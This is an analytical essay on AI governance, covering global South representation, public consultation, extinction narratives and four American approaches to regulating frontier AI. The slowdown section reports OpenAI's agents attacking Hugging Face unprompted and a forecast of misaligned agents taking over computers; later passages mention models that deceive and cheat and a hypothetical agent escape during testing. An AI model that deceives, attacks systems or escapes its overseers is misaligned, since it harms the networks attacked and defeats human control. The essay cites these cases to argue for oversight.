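In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven major international agreements and initiatives on AI from outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly poorer ones, had joined none. Later that year, the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which Gwagwa and Mollema had hoped would let smaller countries bargain together. The compact led to a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with no more than two members from any one country. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, over US objections.

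The panel gives poorer countries a larger role in assessing risks but very little say in the response, because it cannot tell a government or a company what to do. A Kenyan member can write the chapter on cyberattacks, but executives and officials in the United States still decide whether to release the model that makes the attacks easier.

Research on these countries is also thin. Only 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's collection (1%) were mainly about the global South or colonialism. Poorer countries also don't all have the same concerns, so one delegate for "the global South" could easily misrepresent many of them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news about AI from six countries between 2022 and 2024. Risks to society, the economy and the environment got the most coverage overall, but considerably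 less in India and Israel than in South Africa, Australia, Britain and the United States.

### Consultation without control

The obvious remedy is to invite the missing people. Of the three governments that Aaronson and Moreno studied, Australia's made the most serious attempt. From June to August 2023 it received 510 written submissions on a discussion paper about safe and responsible AI. It also held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 smaller meetings with about 200 participants in total. The inquiry into Robodebt published its report during the consultation, which may have encouraged people to respond.

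People chose to take part; the government did not recruit a representative group. It never published who came to the meetings, so outsiders cannot check whether the attendees resembled the population. In January 2024 it published a response that matched concerns to planned measures. For instance, commenters had asked for specialised oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to advise on rules for AI. The group's term ended that September.

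Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. This is a little harsh on Australia, which took on new advisers after people asked it to. But those advisers were experts, so the public contributed evidence but gained no share in the decision.

They also criticise all three governments for hearing from less than 1% of the population, but how people were chosen matters more. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had only 99 ordinary members when it considered the country's abortion law in 2016 and 2017. A polling company recruited them to match the population by age, sex, region and social class, and they heard evidence over five weekends. Most voted to allow abortion for any reason, a parliamentary committee took up much of their advice, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Even this assembly could only make recommendations, and voters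 made the final decision.

Sherry Arnstein, an American planning official, made the classic criticism of consultation in "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969). She called it tokenism when officials invite people's opinions without giving them any power over the result. Officials can then say they listened, which may make a policy look more legitimate without making it so. Some evidence for this comes from Love's analysis of 854 American federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues. Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies discuss comments partly to protect their rules in court.

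An agency may leave a rule unchanged in good faith, since a comment may be mistaken or may support the draft. Love also found that agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. A consultation that gives the public no control may give lobbyists none either, at least through this channel.

Control over the agenda is harder to notice. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked lay people to read stories about how AI might damage the news media and suggest who should do what about it. A second group ranked the suggestions, and a language model turned the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers. This is a cheap way to add public priorities to the evidence. But before the participants saw anything, an expert on the team replaced three of the ten highest-scoring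 harms with others that seemed easier to address through policy. One of the harms removed was changes to people's jobs. The researchers disclosed this and had a practical reason for it, but the participants had no chance to disagree.

Before agreeing to take part, a community group could ask who chooses the questions, what part of the decision is still open, and whether officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation. If the policy is already settled, the group may do better to publish its own proposals. According to AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation*, more than 90 organisations, including trade unions and environmental groups, did this in 2025, launching a "People's AI Action Plan" just before the White House released its own.

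### Extinction and present harms

Some critics think that people who suffer from AI now are left out partly because of talk of extinction. The best test of how such talk affects public opinion is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments from 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

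Researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none, and everyone then rated various risks. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Every group thought AI was more likely to cause these harms than a catastrophe.

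In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, so chance is a reasonable explanation, though a small effect remains possible.

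The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction uses it up. They are much weaker evidence about funding or legislation. Someone can rate both dangers at eight out of ten, but a foundation that spends a dollar on one cannot spend it on the other, and a Senate committee has limited days for hearings. Legislators hear from lobbyists and experts as well as voters. Participants also read only five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for years.

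Evidence about institutions is patchier. Two of the six Senate hearings that Leach studied were about journalism and election deepfakes, so that committee did consider present harms. In Silva and Oduro's collection, the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7%, although safety research grew much faster. This doesn't fit well with the simple claim that safety research displaced ethics research. But at the technical conferences alone, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025, and nobody knows how much ethics research there would have been if safety research had not grown.

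Grant records would provide a more direct test. Researchers could take foundations that began funding work on AI extinction risk around 2023 and similar ones that did not, and compare what each group spent on discrimination, workers' rights and privacy before and after. If that spending fell in the first group and held steady in the second, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

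## Four approaches to regulating frontier AI compared

Americans are debating four main approaches to regulating frontier AI. AI companies could slow down together, with some relief from antitrust law, which protects competition. States could require large developers to disclose how they manage risks. The federal government could require testing and block dangerous models. Or it could keep its written rules light, override state laws and leave hard cases to officials. A government could combine several of these approaches, but they differ in who gains, who bears the burden, who decides, who is left out and which dangers they would reduce.

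### A coordinated slowdown

In the earlier example, the two companies that skip their tests would both be better off if both tested, but neither can risk testing alone. An agreement to slow down could solve that problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed one for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. The attack caused little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

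That is a forecast, though its first premise has support from outside the company. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They were less certain about other claims in an open letter from AI company employees on pacing.

The best argument for slowing down now is that researchers could use the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show how an advanced system might go wrong. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack networks, so researchers can study these failures directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. More than a thousand researchers and employees of AI companies have signed a statement asking governments to help develop ways to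 pace AI, according to the Criminal Law Library Blog. The statement does not call for a halt to research.

Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
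3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had committed itself to the first step and had since begun working with evaluators. The second step is legally risky because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright and judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their effects on competition. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks suspicious because customers usually benefit when competitors try to outdo each other.

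*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei thought certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. They want an injunction and triple damages. The alleged victims include people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026).

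The consumers rely on public statements and press reports, without any internal documents. These are good evidence that executives wanted to coordinate, but weaker evidence that they agreed on a particular limit or that any customer received a worse product as a result. The consumers do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not need to, because the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in a similar case in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled against the society and rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful.

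#### Whether it would be a cartel

The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks telling the companies to stop pretending that they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also denied that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and want to structure safety talks without waiting for new leadership in Washington.

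The suspicion is reasonable, because companies could profit from slowing down even if AI were harmless. Suppose two companies share a market equally, and each spends $20 billion a year training new models to keep up with the other. If both cut this to $10 billion, each saves $10 billion a year and keeps half the market. Customers get slower progress with no gain in safety.

But a safety agreement could bring the same saving, so the saving alone doesn't show which kind of agreement it is. Yandle's scrubber example suggests looking for terms that safety does not explain. An agreement to finish certain tests before using a more powerful model has an obvious safety purpose. Limiting harmless products, fixing subscription prices, or keeping out a competitor that had passed the same tests would have no such purpose.

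A second dispute is whether companies need an antitrust exemption at all. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages useful cooperation and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, but their answers give little support to the companies that wanted a waiver.

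Guidance is easier to correct than a statute, and an agency can limit it to a specific plan. However, consumers can still sue even if the Justice Department has stated in a letter that it does not intend to. Only Congress could give companies reliable protection against a case like the one they now face.

Congress could also take the simpler step of requiring the slowdown itself. If the law made every frontier developer wait, the companies would not need to agree on anything, and American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* makes the related argument that rules set in advance are likely to work better than later antitrust enforcement on the companies that control the underlying technology, which it describes as a small oligopoly.

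#### Evaluators with desks

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and did not delay its share sale. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator whom the company can send away resembles Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

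Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually want a job at Anthropic, and may hesitate to write a report that offends a future employer.

This is convincing against a voluntary scheme, but less fair as a description of what Amodei wants, because he asked governments to require the same access at every frontier company. A legal requirement would stop a company from dismissing its evaluators, but it would not solve the problem with salaries. Paying evaluators through a public agency, funded by a levy on developers, would help with that, as would barring them from taking a job at the company for a year or two afterwards.

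Whether a slowdown would favour Anthropic depends on whom it binds. If it binds everyone equally, the leaders keep their places and challengers lose the chance to overtake them. If it leaves out a strong competitor, such as Meta or a Chinese company, that competitor can catch up. Amodei expects a coordinated slowdown to give developers time without taking away their commercial advantage. That gives them a reason to join and outsiders a reason to read the terms closely.

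#### How much time it would buy

In November, Amodei proposed legislation based on part of the plan. A company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait. The company could still sell the model during that time unless another rule prevented it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much each measure would delay two milestones:

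| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, which Anthropic is trying out, if it continued | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research would continue. These figures are medians from a model, and their ranges are wide. The estimates for the legal rule also generously assume that it covers every improvement, even small ones.

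Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. Amodei hopes that a year or two of extra work would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects the work to take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks only an international agreement could provide enough time. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and a longer waiting period would not settle that.

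Matthew Barnett calculates that a five-month delay could lead to the deaths of about 0.3% of the people now alive, so to be worthwhile for them, it would have to lower the chance of doom by at least 0.3 percentage points. Much of this harm would fall on patients waiting for a cure, and nobody represents them when companies discuss a slowdown. Amodei writes that society must have a say and that pacing would give it time for public debate. But if executives alone set the pace, the public will have no power over the decision, even if it has time to debate it.

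### Disclosure laws with size thresholds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly require the largest developers to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents, and do not slow any developer down.

The strongest argument for starting with disclosure is that it lets governments learn which rules they need before they write them. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why Anthropic preferred this approach until recently. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, so a fixed list of requirements could easily have missed the largest risks. Anthropic had seen this problem with its own safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort. Such mistakes are harder to fix in law, because a legislature may need years to make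 a correction that a company can make to its own policy in a week.

Disclosure also gives officials little power to abuse. No developer needs permission to release a model, so nobody can refuse it for political reasons.

The weakness is that a developer can comply fully and still release a dangerous model. The developer sets its own thresholds, reports that it has met them and releases the model. Publicity will deter a company that fears losing customers or staff, but not one that believes it must release first to survive. The state can punish such a company for a false statement or a broken promise, but not for a bad policy that it described honestly.

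Incident reports could prevent some accidents if they arrive soon enough. Suppose one developer's agents escape during a security test on a Monday, and a rival plans a similar test the following week. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline leaves time to warn the rival, but California's 15-day deadline may not. In either case, the report helps the rival only if the state passes the warning on.

Critics on the left and right see Anthropic's support for these laws as self-interested, but its record does not fit a single motive. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reports that in 2024 the company first opposed SB 1047, California's stricter bill, and then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding, "we are not certain of this". According to Amodei, Anthropic later helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. A company that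 wanted strict rules to burden its rivals would have had good reason to support SB 1047 from the start. Anthropic's hesitation fits better with a wish for weaker rules, or with a sincere belief that strict ones were premature.

These laws largely leave out people who each suffer a small harm, even when there are many of them, like the 10,000 rejected job applicants in the earlier example. They also largely leave out people outside the two states, although those people benefit from what developers publish. A Texan, for example, can read a framework that California required but had no vote on what it must contain.

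States are already going beyond disclosure. The Illinois law requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can establish whether a developer did what it promised, but it does not give anyone the power to stop a release.

### Mandatory testing and the power to block a release

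By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three dangers worse. The government could block a model if its risks were unacceptable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) contrasts this with President Trump's executive order of the same month, which Amodei thought should go further by making testing compulsory.

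This approach directly addresses the weakness of disclosure. Requiring both companies in the earlier race to test their models removes the reward for skipping the tests. It also gives the people at risk an official who can act for them. An evaluator can inspect a model before criminals get it, which the hospital in the earlier example cannot do.

The comparison with aircraft is only partly apt, because aviation regulators have decades of crash investigations and can say fairly precisely what makes a wing safe. Lifland thinks disputed judgements about whether to block an AI model are unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment, but would still rather leave the decision to the government than trust companies to weigh the public's interests. The power to block a release also helps only if testers notice the danger.

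#### From the June essay to the October bill

The important question is what the government would have to prove. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill was much weaker than the June proposals, and in November Amodei set out a stronger position again:

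| | June proposals | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators, who would need no licence | Government agencies, or organisations that they license |
| When the government could block a model | If it presents unacceptable risks in the four areas | If the government shows a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | If it presents an unacceptable risk, after a well-defined administrative process |
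| What happens to state laws | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong | It overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

The June condition on state laws comes from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework that accompanied Amodei's essay. The November position on states comes from passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

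The standard of proof matters because it determines how large a risk the government must tolerate. The hospital assessor in the earlier example would act at a probability of 1%. If a court read the October bill as requiring that a catastrophe be more likely than not, the threshold would be 50%, which makes sense only if delaying a harmless model is as bad as releasing a catastrophic one. A court might accept a lower probability as a "risk", but "imminent" would still exclude a danger that could take a year to appear.

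Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The bill is better evidence of the company's intentions than the essays are, because legislators can enact it, but the draft could also reflect a guess about what Congress would pass. The November essay followed the criticism, so critics may have changed Anthropic's mind, although Amodei had already favoured a stronger power in June.

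#### Whether fair procedures can spread power

People who fear concentrated power object to all these versions because an official who can block a model can ruin a company, and might use that power to hurt a political opponent or help a friend. Amodei answers that neither governments nor companies can safely control AI alone, so each must be able to check the other. He would limit the power to the four named risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His proposal applies the claim he made in his dispute with Gavin Baker, that fair institutions can spread power.

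The best evidence for the claim is that the government already has this power, as the Commerce Department showed in June when it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. The choice is therefore partly about whether that power comes with published criteria, reasons and appeals. A developer that the government treats unfairly is much better off if it can ask a judge to review the decision against a legal standard.

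But a procedure gives power only to people who can use it. If only developers may appeal, they can challenge a decision to block a model, but a hospital cannot challenge a decision to allow it. Large companies can also afford better lawyers and more evidence than small ones. Amodei would partly remedy this by giving anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. Giving affected groups the right to submit evidence and demand written reasons would help the hospital more.

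An agency that routinely reviews every frontier model will influence many more decisions than a department that improvises in emergencies once or twice a year. Fair procedures may make each decision less arbitrary while making the government more powerful overall. That could still be a worthwhile trade-off, particularly if the dangers are large.

Developers above the computing threshold would pay for the tests, and those that already test would have to change the least. Evaluators would gain work and influence. App makers that never train a large model would avoid the direct costs, though they might have to wait for the models they build on. Tests in the four areas would not help people whose main complaint is discrimination or lost work. Amodei would also keep tort liability, the duty to pay for harm caused by carelessness, so a developer could not escape a lawsuit by proving it had passed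 its tests. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

### Preemption and discretionary federal control

A government that wants few written rules can still exert a great deal of control. In 2026, the American government has supported light regulation, but its officials have also intervened decisively.

Federal preemption of state AI laws is one of the lighter approaches. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to block state AI regulation without replacing it with federal rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. Later proposals paired preemption with federal measures. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a blueprint from a frontier developer that would copy the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states. The blueprint would also strengthen the federal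 centre that evaluates frontier models.

Supporters of preemption have good arguments about both democracy and cost. Developers sell the same model in every state, so California's rules affect people in Ohio, who cannot vote in California. One national law would give all Americans a say through Congress. It could also spare developers from repeating the same work. If ten states each demanded a separate $5 million audit, a developer would pay $50 million, although one good audit might satisfy all of them.

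The difference between California's and New York's rules is smaller in practice. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will meet both states' deadlines, provided its reports contain what each state requires. The cost of complying with both laws depends on whether they conflict or merely differ in strictness.

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. A floor protects people everywhere and lets states respond to new dangers. A ceiling gives developers more certainty but stops states from correcting a weak federal law. If Congress takes years to act, a ceiling fixed at today's disclosure rules could leave the whole country with rules that Amodei already considers inadequate. On safety, Mowshowitz would let Congress preempt states only on the narrow matters that a federal law covers, but is more open to preemption on ordinary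 questions such as labelling AI content.

#### Licensing without a licence

Of the two parts of this approach, government discretion matters more. The June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two models off the market, and let them return on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

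The argument for this approach is that it is fast and allows secrecy where secrecy is useful. Officials can learn from classified sources which hospital or power grid an enemy is preparing to attack, and a month's warning lets agencies repair their own systems. Officials can also reverse a mistake quickly. Anthropic's models were available again after 19 days, whereas Congress might have needed years to repeal a bad law. Small developers also benefit, provided officials examine only the most powerful models.

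The same features make the system hard to judge. If the government asks for a delay, a developer that depends on federal contracts or export permission can hardly treat the request as voluntary. Without published criteria, the developer cannot tell whether it failed a test or displeased an official, and a rival cannot tell why it was treated better. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Secrecy about the rules mainly protects the people who apply them, unlike secrecy about a weakness in a power grid, which protects the public.

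None of this proves favouritism. Proving it would require comparing how officials treated similar models from different companies, and the necessary records may be secret. The more certain problem is that Congress, the states, the courts and the public have little say in the decisions. Customers outside the United States have even less, though an American order can take away a model they rely on.

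In September the administration added the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen also applies here, since the auditors will depend on the companies that hire them.

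The administration has also been hostile to the companies' own plan. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Officials compared this to digging a moat because they saw it as a way to keep competitors out. They may be right, but discretionary control can also keep competitors out if only companies with good connections in Washington can get a difficult model released.

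### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies are paying to promote most of these positions. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to federal disclosures. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so the gap does not measure how much each company cares about AI rules. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic also intended to give "substantial financial backing" to its proposals on testing and lost jobs.

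Both sides have received campaign money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

These groups had mixed results in the first contests where they spent money. In North Carolina's Democratic primary in March, a committee linked to Public First supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In Illinois two weeks later, Leading the Future's Democratic arm supported two former members of Congress, Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Three races cannot show what the money achieved, because the winners might have won without it, and donors often prefer candidates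 who already look strong.

The spending still matters when weighing the arguments. Sacks's side describes AI safety as a campaign by wealthy interests, which is partly true given Anthropic's spending, but investors who would profit from light rules are also spending heavily. Workers and patients can vote, but few have a committee with $20 million to spend on their behalf. A politician who sees money on both sides may keep quiet about AI to avoid becoming a target, and donation records would not show that influence.

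The November elections will change who writes the rules. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Many issues besides AI shaped that result, and President Trump can still veto a bill. Unless Congress and the president agree, or two-thirds of each house overrides his veto, states will keep passing laws and federal officials will keep using their discretion.

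### The four approaches side by side

In this table, K marks what is known from laws, proposals or reports of events; I marks what is inferred from a rule's terms or from people's incentives; and U marks what is unknown.

| | Coordinated slowdown | Disclosure laws | Testing and power to block | Preemption and discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gains** | I: The public, if researchers use the time well; leading developers, if rivals slow down too | K: Customers, researchers and rivals, who can read safety frameworks | I: People exposed to the four risks; evaluators; developers that already test | I: Developers that want one national rule; companies on good terms with officials |
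| **Who pays** | I: Customers and patients who wait for better AI<br>U: How much they lose | K: Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million<br>U: What they have spent | K: Under the June proposals, developers above a computing threshold<br>U: The cost of the tests | K: Developers whose models officials restrict<br>I: Residents of states that lose stronger laws |
| **Who decides** | K: Company executives, unless Congress sets the pace | K: Developers choose their thresholds and states enforce the duties | K: The government, under every version<br>U: What it would have to prove | K: Federal officials, or Congress when it preempts states<br>U: The officials' criteria |
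| **Who is absent** | I: Customers, smaller developers and people abroad | I: People who suffer many small harms | I: People harmed by discrimination or job loss; hospitals, if only developers can appeal | I: The public, state governments and foreign customers |
| **Danger it would reduce** | I: Loss of control as AI speeds up AI research<br>U: Whether a few months are enough | I: Carelessness that publicity deters<br>U: Whether it has prevented an accident | I: Dangers that testers can detect before release<br>U: How many they would miss | I: Security threats that officials recognise early<br>U: Whether the June restrictions prevented any harm |
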